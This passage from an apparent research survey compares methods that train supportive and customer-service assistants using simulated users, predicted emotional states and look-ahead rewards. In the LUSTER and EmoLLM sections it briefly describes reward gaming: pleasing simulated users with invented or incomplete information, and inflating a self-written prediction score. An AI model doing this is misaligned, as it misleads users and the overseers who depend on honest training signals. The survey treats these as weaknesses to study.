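|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, with emotion labels | 54.7 | 0.342 | 1.50 |
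| Plus emotion reward | 49.0 | 0.404 | 2.19 |
| Plus task reward | 56.9 | 0.339 | 1.89 |
| Plus both rewards | 58.0 | 0.352 | 1.71 |

The emotion reward made simulated users happier but lowered the assistant's success rate. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to please simulated users even when its replies contained invented or incomplete information. Combining the two rewards gave the highest success rate. With another base model, Phi-3.5-mini, however, the emotion reward alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%.

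Feng and colleagues also had paid participants complete tasks with LUSTER and with a simpler version that had no emotion labels or reinforcement learning. Average sentiment after the conversation was 4.22 out of 5 for LUSTER and 4.05 for the simpler version. Participants said they got what they needed 90.9% of the time with LUSTER and 87.8% with the simpler version, but with about 100 ratings per system, this difference could easily be chance. The two systems also differ in both the labels and the two rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the emotion reward.

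LUSTER asked for clarification more often, in 72.7% of these conversations compared with 53.1%, but not all of its requests were useful. When one participant who already had the information wrote "ok cool thanks!", LUSTER asked what day they wanted to travel.

### Asking the model to take the user's side

*EmoLLM*, by Zhang and colleagues, predicts more than a label and draws on appraisal theory, the idea in psychology that emotions depend on how people judge a situation against their goals and their ability to cope. For example, whether a deadline frightens or excites someone might depend on whether they think they can meet it.

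The model is Qwen3-8B. It first learns to reason in a fixed order before replying: the facts, what the user needs, how they see the situation, what they feel, and which strategy to use. The reinforcement learning that follows adds a step called *reverse-perspective reasoning*. After writing a reply $y$ to the history $h$, the model gets a prompt to take the user's role and predict their new state:

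$$\hat s^{(1)}=T(h,y),\qquad \hat s^{(k+1)}=T(h,y,\hat s^{(k)})$$

$T$ is the model itself under the user-role prompt. Each state $\hat s$ is a short summary of the user's needs, appraisals and emotions. The model repeats the prediction for $n$ steps, where $n$ is between one and three, and each step builds on the previous state.

These formulas include no further assistant replies, so a three-step prediction covers only how the user's reaction to one reply might develop. A three-turn rollout also includes what the assistant would do next. This difference matters for clarifying questions, which usually help only when the assistant uses the answer.

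A judge, GPT-5-mini, then scores the final predicted state on whether it fits the conversation, is psychologically plausible, and agrees with the strategy the model chose. After training, the model replies without making these predictions.

The prompt printed in the paper has a slightly different order. The model is told to make the predictions in its private reasoning, before the final reply, and then to choose a strategy based on them. This order lets the predictions improve the reply directly, as a form of planning, as well as through the reward.

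### A plausible prediction can be a bad outcome

A reply that hurts the user can still get the full score for plausibility if the model predicts the hurt. In the paper's example, a user has a deadline the next day, their manager wants another revision tonight, and they feel like shutting down. The candidate reply tells them to make a checklist and finish one section at a time. The model predicts that they will stay anxious and may feel even more pressured by being told what they "should" do. Zhang and colleagues say that such replies get a lower reward. Because the prediction is sensible, any lower score would have to come from the check against the strategy, which was to calm the user first and then suggest one small step. The predicted anxiety shows that the reply didn't achieve this.

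That check links the prediction to the user's benefit only if the model chose a helpful strategy. The model could also pass the check by predicting, too optimistically, that the strategy worked.

The full reward for a conversation has five parts:

| Part | What it scores | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reliability | Whether the reply is factual and fits the context | Every turn |
| Reasoning quality | Whether the facts, needs, emotions and strategy fit together | Every turn |
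| Reverse perspective | Whether the predicted reaction is plausible and consistent | Every turn |
| Overthinking penalty | Unnecessary reasoning or prediction | Every turn |
| Emotional outcome | How much the user's emotional state improves from start to finish | Whole conversation |

The emotional outcome, the part that rewards helping, is the user's final emotional score minus their initial one, so an improvement from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale is worth 2 before weighting. The paper doesn't give the weights of the five parts, so it isn't clear how much this improvement counts compared with the four rewards the model collects at every turn.

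None of the parts measures how much an individual reply helps. The emotional outcome covers the whole conversation, and the reverse-perspective score applies to individual replies but measures how good a prediction is.

The paper calls the emotional scores "predicted" but doesn't make clear whether the model predicts them itself or a judge assigns them after reading the simulated user's messages. If the model predicts them, it could increase its reward just by predicting happier endings, whereas with a judge it would have to change what the simulated user writes.

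### Results in four settings

Zhang and colleagues tested EmoLLM on scenarios based on 100 conversations from each of four collections: EmpatheticDialogues for emotional support, MSDialog for technical help, MedDialog for medical questions, and review comments on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They reduced each conversation to a short scenario and an opening message. A simulated user continued from there, and a judge decided after each reply whether the user had reached a satisfactory emotional resolution.

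Each cell shows the success rate in percent, followed by the average number of assistant replies in successful conversations.

| Method | EmpatheticDialogues | MSDialog | MedDialog | ICLR comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 88.7 / 3.03 | 77.6 / 3.27 | 89.2 / 2.92 | 83.4 / 1.64 |
| ICL-AIF | 91.3 / 2.29 | 81.5 / 2.81 | 92.7 / 2.31 | 86.4 / 1.35 |
| RLFF-ESC | 90.8 / 2.49 | 80.6 / 2.96 | 92.4 / 2.44 | 86.0 / 1.39 |
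| PERM | 91.8 / 2.22 | 82.1 / 2.74 | 94.0 / 2.28 | 88.3 / 1.26 |
| EmoLLM | 92.1 / 1.87 | 83.2 / 2.86 | 95.3 / 2.18 | 96.2 / 1.21 |

PERM is a reinforcement-learning method that uses feedback on empathy and helpfulness. EmoLLM has the highest success rate in all four settings. It leads PERM by 7.9 points on the ICLR comments, but by only 0.3 to 1.3 points in the other three settings. With 100 scenarios, a point is about one conversation. On MSDialog, PERM needed fewer replies than EmoLLM and left users in a slightly better emotional state.

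On EmpatheticDialogues, EmoLLM's success rate was only 1.3 points higher than RLFF-ESC's, but it needed fewer replies, 1.87 on average compared with 2.49. Still, two replies seem unlikely to settle most people's distress. Even the untrained model succeeded in 88.7% of conversations, so the simulated users were easy to satisfy and left little room for improvement.

The results have other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only once and averaged the results of three test runs. Three runs of 100 conversations could give a success rate of 92.0% or 92.3%, but not the reported 92.1%, so the test may not have been run exactly as described. They also used the same simulator, GPT-5-mini, in training and testing, so EmoLLM may have learned what works with GPT-5-mini in particular.

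The most relevant comparison removes the reverse-perspective rewards and keeps the rest of the training. Without these rewards, success falls from 92.1% to 87.2% on EmpatheticDialogues, which is below the untrained model, and from 96.2% to 93.2% on the ICLR comments. The user's final emotional state drops by 0.22 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale across the four settings, and empathy ratings drop by 0.22 to 0.38.

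Successful conversations became slightly shorter without these rewards, but this isn't necessarily an improvement. The average length excludes failed conversations, so it falls if the slowest conversations stop succeeding.

The drop in quality in every setting is reasonable evidence that the prediction helps with simulated users, but it doesn't show why. Making predictions may teach the model to consider the user's reaction, and the reward for plausibility may add little to that. A version that makes the same predictions but gets no reward for them would test this. It is also unclear whether "reverse-perspective rewards" includes the emotional outcome. If it does, the drop may partly come from no longer rewarding emotional improvement.

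Other results suggest that the reinforcement learning as a whole taught the model more than a kind tone. The first stage of training lowered factual accuracy on medical questions from 87.5% to 76.1%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 91.9%. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the reward includes factual reliability. The full method also raised the success rate of a different base model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 71.4% to 95.6% on EmpatheticDialogues.

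Blinded human raters compared conversations from EmoLLM, the untrained model and a model trained by imitation, but in only 25 scenarios from each collection. EmoLLM had the best average rank in every setting, between 1.43 and 1.48, where 1 is best. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an internal check, not a formal human evaluation, and it didn't include RLFF-ESC.

### Why RLFF-ESC scores 90.8% here and 41.5% in its own paper

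RLFF-ESC scored about twice as high when Zhang and colleagues reran it, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The rerun used different scenarios, a newer base model and a different simulator from the original test by Yang and colleagues. It also required only one yes from the judge after any reply to count a success, whereas the original test required ten answers to average above 0.5.

With a standard prompt and no additional training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 16.9% of conversations in Yang and colleagues' test, while Qwen3-8B succeeded in 88.7% in the later test. No experiment has shown how much of this gap comes from the base model and how much from an easier test.

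The average lengths aren't comparable either, because the rerun leaves failures out and Yang and colleagues apparently count each one as eight turns.

Even the ranking of the methods changed. RLFF-ESC beat ICL-AIF by 13 points with Qwen in Yang and colleagues' test, but ICL-AIF was slightly ahead in all four settings of the rerun. RLFF-ESC's advantage may therefore depend on the test. The rerun doesn't prove the original result wrong, though, because nearly every method succeeded in it, so it can't distinguish them well.

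### Predicted states compared with full rollouts

State prediction should take less computation than a rollout. With CollabLLM's settings, scoring one reply takes up to six simulated user messages and six further assistant replies, across three futures of two turns each. A three-step prediction in EmoLLM takes three short summaries and one score from the judge. LUSTER needs a simulated message and an emotion for each candidate. MultiESC writes no future messages, but it has to plan before every reply to a real user, while the other methods look ahead only in training.

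EmoLLM achieves only part of this saving. Its training conversations last up to eight turns, with four candidate replies at each turn, and the simulator writes an answer to every candidate. This can require up to 32 user messages per conversation, on top of the predictions. *MICA*, by a different group of Zhang and colleagues, needs neither branching nor separate predictions.

The two approaches also differ in what a person can inspect. With a rollout, they can read the conversation to see whether the simulated user gave in too easily, and in a coding task they can run the program. A predicted state contains no conversation, but it gives a reason, such as "the reply assumes the user is already able to organise the work". A researcher could use these reasons to find out what kind of mistake the model predicts users will mind. Zhang and colleagues caution that EmoLLM's reasoning may not faithfully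 describe how the model reached its reply. MultiESC offers the least to inspect because it predicts a number for a sequence of strategy names.

The biggest risk with EmoLLM's approach is that the model being trained writes the prediction that helps determine its own reward. A separate judge gives the score, but the model can raise it either by writing a better reply or by writing a prediction that the judge finds more convincing. For example, "The user feels somewhat understood but still worried" would be plausible after almost any reply, so a model that learned to predict this every time could score well without becoming more helpful.

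Rollouts avoid this problem because the policy doesn't write the user's side. The policy can still exploit a simulator's weaknesses, but only through its own replies. *EIBench*, by Zhu and colleagues, and LUSTER also let the simulator, not the policy, determine the user's emotional reaction.

For every candidate reply, EmoLLM's training already produces both a predicted emotional state and the simulated user's response. Comparing the two would show whether the predictions are accurate or merely plausible, at least for that simulator, but Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison. Researchers could run a similar test on real people with ESConv by having the model predict help-seekers' next ratings from the replies they actually received.

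## How far to look ahead, how many futures to sample, and what it costs

The two main settings for rollouts are how many turns to simulate and how many futures to sample for each reply. Simulating more turns gives a reply's effect more time to appear, but it also makes the score depend more on the simulated user. Sampling more futures makes each score less dependent on chance. Both require more computation.

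### CollabLLM's test of the window

Wu and colleagues trained writing assistants with windows of one, two and three turns and compared them with assistants each trained on one of three immediate rewards. The first was a language model's rating of helpfulness, and the second was the task score alone, which for documents is BLEU. The third combined the task score, length and interactivity, as the multiturn-aware reward does, but did not look past the reply, so it is the same reward with a window of zero.

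This is CollabLLM's most direct test of whether looking ahead matters. The assistants trained with look-ahead achieved higher BLEU, wrote fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity than those trained on immediate rewards (window zero). The window-zero version keeps the judge that favors questions and the length penalty, so neither alone can explain the difference. Longer windows generally helped, and Wu and colleagues chose two turns as a compromise between results and computation.

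The window-zero control shows that looking ahead beats scoring the current draft, but it doesn't show whether looking ahead beats every reward that skips the simulation. If the assistant opens with a question, no draft exists yet, so the question gets a BLEU score near zero however useful it is. A better immediate reward could use a judge's estimate of how much the user's answer would help.

The comparison also covers only document writing, and it used simulated users in both training and tests. Wu and colleagues didn't repeat it for code or mathematics, where the final result is easier to check.

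The training conversations were also short, averaging 4.6 turns for documents, 5.3 for code and 5.1 for mathematics. With a two-turn window, the score for the first reply covers three turns, and the score for the third reply usually covers the rest of the conversation. Windows of one to three turns are therefore a sensible range to test for these tasks, but they are a poor guide for emotional support, where some methods train on conversations of up to 30 turns.

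### What an early stop can miss

In *EmoLLM*, Zhang and colleagues give a theorem about the error from stopping early. It assumes that every turn earns a reward and that a reward $k$ turns ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as one now, as in MICA's return. Let $Q$ be the true value of a reply and $Q^{(n)}$ the value of the first $n$ turns only. If no single reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

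$$\left|Q-Q^{(n)}\right|\le\frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}R_{\max}$$

The proof is short. The missing turns can contribute at most $\gamma^nR_{\max}+\gamma^{n+1}R_{\max}+\dots$, and this geometric series adds up to the right-hand side.

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a largest reward of 1, the bound is 10 at $n=0$, 9 at $n=1$ and 7.29 at $n=3$. The most that any conversation could earn is also 10, and three turns of look-ahead reduce the worst possible error by only 27%. Getting the bound below 1 takes 22 turns.

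The bound is loose because it allows for a conversation that never ends and earns the largest reward at every later turn. EmoLLM's training conversations have at most eight turns, so the turns after the third could contribute at most 2.99 of a possible 5.70, which is still more than half.

With $\gamma=0.5$, the bound is much lower (2, 1 and 0.25 for the same three values of $n$), but only because a smaller $\gamma$ gives later turns less weight. If the person's mood at the end matters as much as their next message, a bound computed with a small $\gamma$ understates the problem.

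The theorem also doesn't describe EmoLLM's training reward, because EmoLLM's judge scores whether the user's last predicted state is plausible and doesn't sum discounted rewards. CollabLLM doesn't fit the theorem either, because it scores the conversation as a whole. Its three terms allow totals between −1 and 2, so stopping early could in principle change the score by up to 3. This error needn't shrink steadily as the window gets longer. For example, a program that fails its tests until the final correction gets no task credit if the conversation stops any earlier.

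Zhang and colleagues tested different look-ahead depths on EmpatheticDialogues. Success rates and empathy ratings rose as the number of prediction steps went from one to three, and the gains shrank after that. They think prediction errors build up and cancel the benefit of looking further ahead.

This is plausible, but they didn't measure the prediction errors, and there are other possible reasons. The full model already succeeded in 92.1% of these conversations, which left little room for improvement. The training reward also includes a penalty for unnecessary look-ahead, which may discourage deeper predictions even when they are accurate. And with 100 scenarios and one training run per model, a difference of a point or two between depths could easily be due to chance.

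### How errors in the simulated user add up

A longer window covers more of the future but relies on more simulated messages. *Total variation* is one measure of how far these messages are from real ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If real users answer a question 60% of the time and simulated users answer it 70% of the time, the total variation is at least 0.1.

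Suppose each simulated user turn is off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, and the final reward is between 0 and 1. After $n$ turns, the average reward can be off by up to $n\varepsilon$.

The reason is that a real and a simulated conversation with the same assistant can be paired so that they stay identical at each user turn with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that they have diverged by turn $n$ is then at most $n\varepsilon$, and once they have, their rewards can differ by at most 1.

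With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the reward could be off by 0.2 after two turns and by 0.8 after eight. These are worst-case errors, since many differences in what a user writes don't affect the outcome.

These invented numbers show how two kinds of error can favour a medium-length look-ahead window. The part of a reply's effect that the window misses starts at 0.40 and halves with each extra turn, while the simulated user adds 0.05 of error per turn.

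| Simulated turns | Missed effect | Simulator error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Looking ahead two or three turns would be best here. A longer window would work better with a more realistic simulated user, and a single turn might be best with a worse one.

Fortunately, training doesn't need every score to be accurate, because most methods only compare replies. Write the simulated score of a reply as its true value $Q$ plus an error $b$. The difference between replies A and B is then

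$$\hat Q_A-\hat Q_B=(Q_A-Q_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

If the simulated user is too easy to please and raises both scores by 0.2, the errors cancel when the scores are compared, so DPO's rankings and GRPO's advantages don't change.

RLFF-ESC lacks this protection because its labels depend on a fixed cut-off. If the simulated person cheers up too easily, every reply in the group can be labelled 1 when it should be 0.

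Errors that favour one reply over the other don't cancel under any of these methods. For example, a simulated user who answers every question raises the scores of replies that ask questions but not of replies that guess. In the worst case, the errors have opposite signs and the comparison is off by $2n\varepsilon$.

### How many futures to sample

Even a perfect simulated user would give noisy scores, because the same reply can lead to a good conversation one time and a bad one the next. Suppose reply A leads to success 60% of the time and reply B 40% of the time. If we sample three futures for each, A gets more successes than B 54% of the time, they tie 28% of the time, and B gets more 18% of the time.

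| Futures per reply | Better reply wins | Tie | Worse reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 12% | 13% |
| 30 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

A gap of 20 percentage points is large for two replies from the same model. If the success rates were 55% and 45%, sampling three futures per reply would rank the better reply first only 44% of the time and the worse one first 26% of the time.

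Picking the best of several candidates is even harder. Suppose one reply leads to a good outcome in 60% of futures and three others each do so in 40%. Simulating three futures per reply and breaking ties at random would identify the best reply 45% of the time, compared with 25% for picking a reply at random.

In CollabLLM, the length and interactivity terms usually break ties in task success. These ties are common with few sampled futures, so the judge's preferences have more influence than you would expect from the formula.

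Noise in the rankings is less harmful than it looks because training uses thousands of comparisons, and wrong rankings partly cancel out as long as right ones are more common. An error in the simulated user doesn't cancel out, because it biases the rankings in the same direction every time.

Sampling three futures per reply may not be a good use of the budget. Six rollouts are enough to compare one pair of replies with three futures each, or three pairs with one future each. If one reply in each pair succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, the single pair gives on average 0.54 right rankings and 0.18 wrong ones, while the three pairs give 1.08 right and 0.48 wrong. The surplus of right over wrong rankings is 0.60 with three pairs and 0.37 with one.

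The extra pairs require more histories, more candidate replies and more training steps, and they also produce more wrong labels. Sampling one future per reply, as RLFF-ESC does, may therefore be reasonable. Wu and colleagues varied the look-ahead window but always sampled three futures, so their results don't show whether three was a good choice.

### Counting the model calls

Each simulated turn needs two messages. For $m$ replies, $k$ futures and a window of $w$ turns, the rollouts therefore need up to $2mkw$ messages and $mk$ judgements. Four replies with three futures of two turns each need 48 messages and 12 judgements, on top of writing the four replies. These are the totals for other windows:

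| Window | Simulated messages | Judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 24 | 12 |
| 2 | 48 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 12 |

Some rollouts end early, which lowers the totals, but they still grow quickly. CollabLLM's ready-made training data contains 7,457 turns across the three tasks. With four candidates at each turn, building it would have taken up to 358,000 simulated messages and 89,000 judgements. Wu and colleagues do not report the running time or financial cost.

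Some messages also take more compute than others. CollabLLM's simulated user writes private notes, so it produces much more text than the assistant sees. Every call also processes the conversation so far, so later turns take more compute.

All 12 futures can run at once on enough hardware, but the messages within each future have to be generated one after another. Doubling the number of futures therefore mostly requires more computers, while doubling the look-ahead window also roughly doubles the wait.

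### From branches to complete conversations

Running every simulation to the end of the conversation removes the need to choose how many turns to look ahead. REFUEL, the method from *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), does this for pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues pick the starting turn at random and have the current model write the conversation up to it, so the model trains on the kinds of situations its own replies lead to. A model trained only on the last replies of old conversations may do badly when its own earlier replies lead somewhere unfamiliar.

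However, REFUEL gets only one comparison from two complete endings. Several newer methods instead simulate a few complete conversations and give credit to every reply in them.

Sampling complete conversations can take far fewer messages than simulating futures for each candidate reply. For an eight-turn conversation with four candidates at every turn, CollabLLM's two-turn window and three futures per candidate take up to 416 messages to write and score the 32 candidates. Four complete eight-turn conversations also contain 32 replies but take only 64 messages. However, each reply then gets only one future, which is the rest of its own conversation.

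The disadvantage is that the replies no longer share a history. Suppose two simulated conversations begin with the same message from someone who is upset about work. In one, the assistant asks what happened, and the person says that their manager shouted at them. In the other, the assistant suggests a walk, and the person replies "ok". Both assistants then write "That sounds really hard". The sentence might help a lot in the first conversation and do nothing in the second, so its score depends partly on the earlier turns.

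Some methods for software agents avoid this problem by comparing actions taken from the same state, for example when several attempts reach the same web page. Such matches are rare in free conversation. Zhang and colleagues note in *MICA* that simulated support conversations usually diverge from the first turn.

The mismatch mainly adds noise, because over many conversations the same kind of reply will sometimes come at an easy moment and sometimes at a hard one. Subtracting an average score doesn't bias the direction of training, as long as the average doesn't depend on the reply being scored. But with the extra noise, a method may need more conversations to learn the same thing.

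### MICA: distance to a target state

Zhang and colleagues describe the user's state in MICA with three numbers, one each for how much cognitive, affective and proactive empathy the person still needs. Roughly speaking, these are needs for understanding, comfort and encouragement to act. At the target state, all three numbers are zero. After each reply, a judge updates them, and the immediate reward is the reduction in distance to the target:

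$$r_t=\sqrt{x_{t-1}^2+y_{t-1}^2+z_{t-1}^2}-\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}$$

For example, someone who starts at (3, 4, 0) is at a distance of 5. If a comforting reply moves them to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls to 3 and the reply gets a reward of 2.

With this reward, an assistant gains nothing by upsetting the person and then comforting them, because the second reply only recovers what the first one lost.

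MICA calculates its return from these rewards with a $\gamma$ of 0.95. It then puts the return and the immediate reward on a common scale and weights them equally.

The table gives a rough test of whether looking ahead helps. It shows average scores over three runs on EMPA, a benchmark with simulated people who need support. One alternative to looking ahead, GRPO, gives every reply the same credit for the whole conversation, and another rewards only the immediate improvement.

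| Base model | Untrained | Whole conversation | Immediate improvement | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA beats the immediate reward by 4.6 to 7.9 points, and the runs vary by less than 2 points. The return may not explain the whole gain, because the two methods also scale their rewards differently. But when Zhang and colleagues varied only the weight of the return from 0 to 1, values between 0.5 and 0.7 did best on EMPA. In this simulation, looking ahead therefore improves on using the immediate improvement alone, and works best when the two are combined.

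### EIBench: dividing the credit for one ending

Zhu and colleagues compute turn rewards differently for the scenarios in *EIBench*, which include calming an angry user and winning back trust after a mistake. Their simulated user tracks negative emotion and the relationship on scales from 0 to 100. The turn reward $r_t$ is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100.

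The reply's advantage combines this with the outcome of the conversation:

$$A_t=A_{\mathrm{outcome}}+15\,(r_t-\bar r)$$

$A_{\mathrm{outcome}}$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on the final state, and $\bar r$ is the average turn reward in that conversation. Subtracting $\bar r$ makes the turn credits add up to zero, so they can shift credit from one reply to another but can't raise the total for the conversation. The factor of 15 is there because the turn rewards are usually tiny compared with the outcome advantage.

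This method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from −22.4 to +22.4. On this scale, 0 means the simulated user ends up where they started and 100 means they reach the scenario's target. Training on the outcome alone reached −4.9, and adding the turn rewards without subtracting their average reached +10.0. With a simulated user from another model family, the full method scored +16.6, compared with −23.7 for the untrained model.

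However, the turn credit itself doesn't look ahead, which can penalize questions. Suppose a question changes nothing at first, the next reply reduces negative emotion by 10 points, and the one after that reduces it by another 10 and improves the relationship by 10. The turn rewards are 0, 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.05. If the outcome advantage is 0.5, the question gets −0.25, while the later replies get 0.5 and 1.25.

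Training would therefore make the question less likely, even though the conversation went well and the question may have made the later replies possible. MICA's return would credit the question with some of the later improvement. Zhu and colleagues' results show that their scheme works well overall in simulation, but not how it affects useful questions whose benefit comes late.

### The next message as evidence

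In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by looking at what kind of message the user sends next. Their method, feedback-aware credit assignment (FACA), trains customer-service agents that can look up bookings or change a phone plan. The main reward is 1 if the task ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

The simulated user gives each of its messages a label that the agent doesn't see. The label is +1 if the message confirms something, closes the conversation or gives information that the agent asked for, 0 if it is vague, and −1 if it asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal. The label becomes credit for everything the agent did after the user's previous message.

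FACA compares these labels across conversations at the same turn number and adds the result to the outcome advantage at half weight. If four conversations have labels of +1, +1, 0 and −1 at some turn, the added credits are about 0.45, 0.45, −0.15 and −0.75. A question that the user answers can therefore get credit immediately, but a pointless question gets just as much if the user answers it.

The labels help most obviously when all sampled conversations for a task succeed or all fail, because their outcome advantages are then zero. This happened in 39% of the groups for the 8-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 14-billion-parameter one. FACA can still learn from such a group if the users reacted differently during the conversations.

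Zhao and colleagues compared FACA with the same training on outcomes alone, using three training runs for each model size. FACA raised average success across nine customer-service tests from 34.7% to 40.6% for the smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the larger one.

They also checked whether the labels' meaning and timing mattered, in a single run with the smaller model:

| Credit from the user's reaction | Average success (%) |
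|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Correct labels for the preceding actions | 39.4 |
| Labels shifted by one turn | 33.9 |
| Random labels | 32.7 |
| Labels with the sign reversed | 15.1 |

The gain disappears if the labels are random or belong to a neighbouring turn, so it doesn't come just from giving different replies different amounts of credit.

For the larger model, nearly all of the average improvement comes from two of the nine tests, both about telecom support. Success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one and from 50.6% to 82.7% on the other. The average across the remaining seven tests rose by only about 0.4 points.

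Zhao and colleagues offer a reasonable explanation. In the telecom tests, the user has to change settings on their own phone and report what happened, so the next message often reveals whether the agent's instruction worked. But when an airline agent changes a booking in a database, the user may thank the agent without knowing it made a mistake.

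## How simulated users differ from people, and what that does to the trained assistant

A look-ahead reward scores future turns that the simulator generates, so the simulator determines which conversations the policy is trained on and how they turn out. An unrealistic simulator leads to wrong scores in both testing and training. It does more damage in training because those scores are the rewards, so the assistant changes to fit them, while a test leaves the assistant unchanged.

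The policy also gets no practice with situations the simulator never produces. If simulated users never lose patience, the reward never reflects how the policy treats an impatient person.

Suh and colleagues treat the user as the assistant's environment, because the user determines what situation follows each reply. They argue that role-played users make this environment almost predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. CollabLLM samples three simulated futures per reply, but with a predictable user all three may look alike, so their agreement is weak evidence of how three different people would react.

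### Polite customers who explain everything

The most detailed comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took the simulator's place in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and shop orders. Each person read a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered the same 165 tasks. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer.

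The table compares people with GPT-4o, the model that Yang and colleagues used to play people in distress when they tested RLFF-ESC.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In 1,000 messages from GPT-4o, an assistant would see about 10 short ones. In 1,000 messages from people, it would see about 290.

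Simulated customers also gave more details at once. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned on messages from real users, included 4.8 identifiers (such as order numbers) per message, compared with 2.6 for people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one might just ask for help with a return. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to accuse the agent of something, while simulated customers often politely suggested another way to proceed. The researchers counted these reactions by searching all messages for certain words and patterns, so some may not have been responses to a mistake by the agent.

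All this made the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues score each behaviour with the formula

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

where $M$ is the simulator's value and $H$ is the value for people. GPT-4o gets 2 × 1.0 / 30.0 × 100 = 6.7 for short messages and 47.6 for politeness. The researchers average such scores within four areas of behaviour. Their overall index is the mean of these four averages and two further scores, one for how closely the agent's success rate matches its success with people and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

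| Customer | Style | Sharing information | Clarifying | Reacting to errors | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | 49.7 | 73.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.6 | 84.7 | 70.2 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

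DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most realistic of the 31 models, but it scored well below humans. A more capable model isn't reliably a more realistic user. For example, GPT-5 scored about the same as GPT-4o-mini, the small model that plays the user in CollabLLM, though with a different prompt there.

The index compares averages, so it can miss a lack of variety. A simulator that was polite in 15.3% of its messages to every agent would get a perfect score for politeness, even if real customers ranged from always polite to never polite.

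*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, and these errors can cancel out in an overall average. Switching the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

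The simulated users in Seshadri and colleagues' study were least like real users when standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant trained with them might therefore serve these speakers worse than others. This is an inference, because the researchers studied the use of simulated users to test agents, not to train them.

Simulators can also misjudge the result of a conversation. When GPT-5.1 rated the agent in Zhou and colleagues' study, it scored human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, which is more than half the length of the scale. It also overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points, but slightly underestimated how often the task succeeded. People's judgments also differed from the benchmark's automatic check of the final database. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be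 successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. People may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see the database.

These habits can distort a look-ahead reward in either direction, depending on the simulator's instructions, even when the same kind of model plays the user. A simulated customer who volunteers every detail makes clarifying questions look less useful than they are with real people, so the reward for asking them can be too low. CollabLLM's simulated user is deliberately vague, which can make that reward too high.

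Neither study involved people seeking emotional support, and Zhou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to clinical or open-ended social conversations. Consistent with those results, though, Hong and colleagues found ordinary language models too agreeable as help-seekers. If a simulated person politely accepts advice that a real one would reject, RLFF-ESC rewards the assistant for giving it. Researchers could test this directly by showing a simulated help-seeker the supporter's messages from an ESConv conversation and comparing its ratings with the real person's.

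### Writers and students

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks closer to CollabLLM's, and five of its researchers had also worked on CollabLLM. The team collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used one of nine assistants to solve a mathematics problem or write a document. GPT-4o then simulated users doing the same tasks.

| Average words per user message | Mathematics | Documents |
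|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before each message | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning and with a profile of the real user | 23.5 | 58.2 |

The simulated students were polite and spelled out their whole line of thought. Profiles describing how a particular person writes and behaves brought the messages closer to human length, but GPT-4o still tended not to reproduce some habits, such as making grammar mistakes or avoiding formal mathematical notation.

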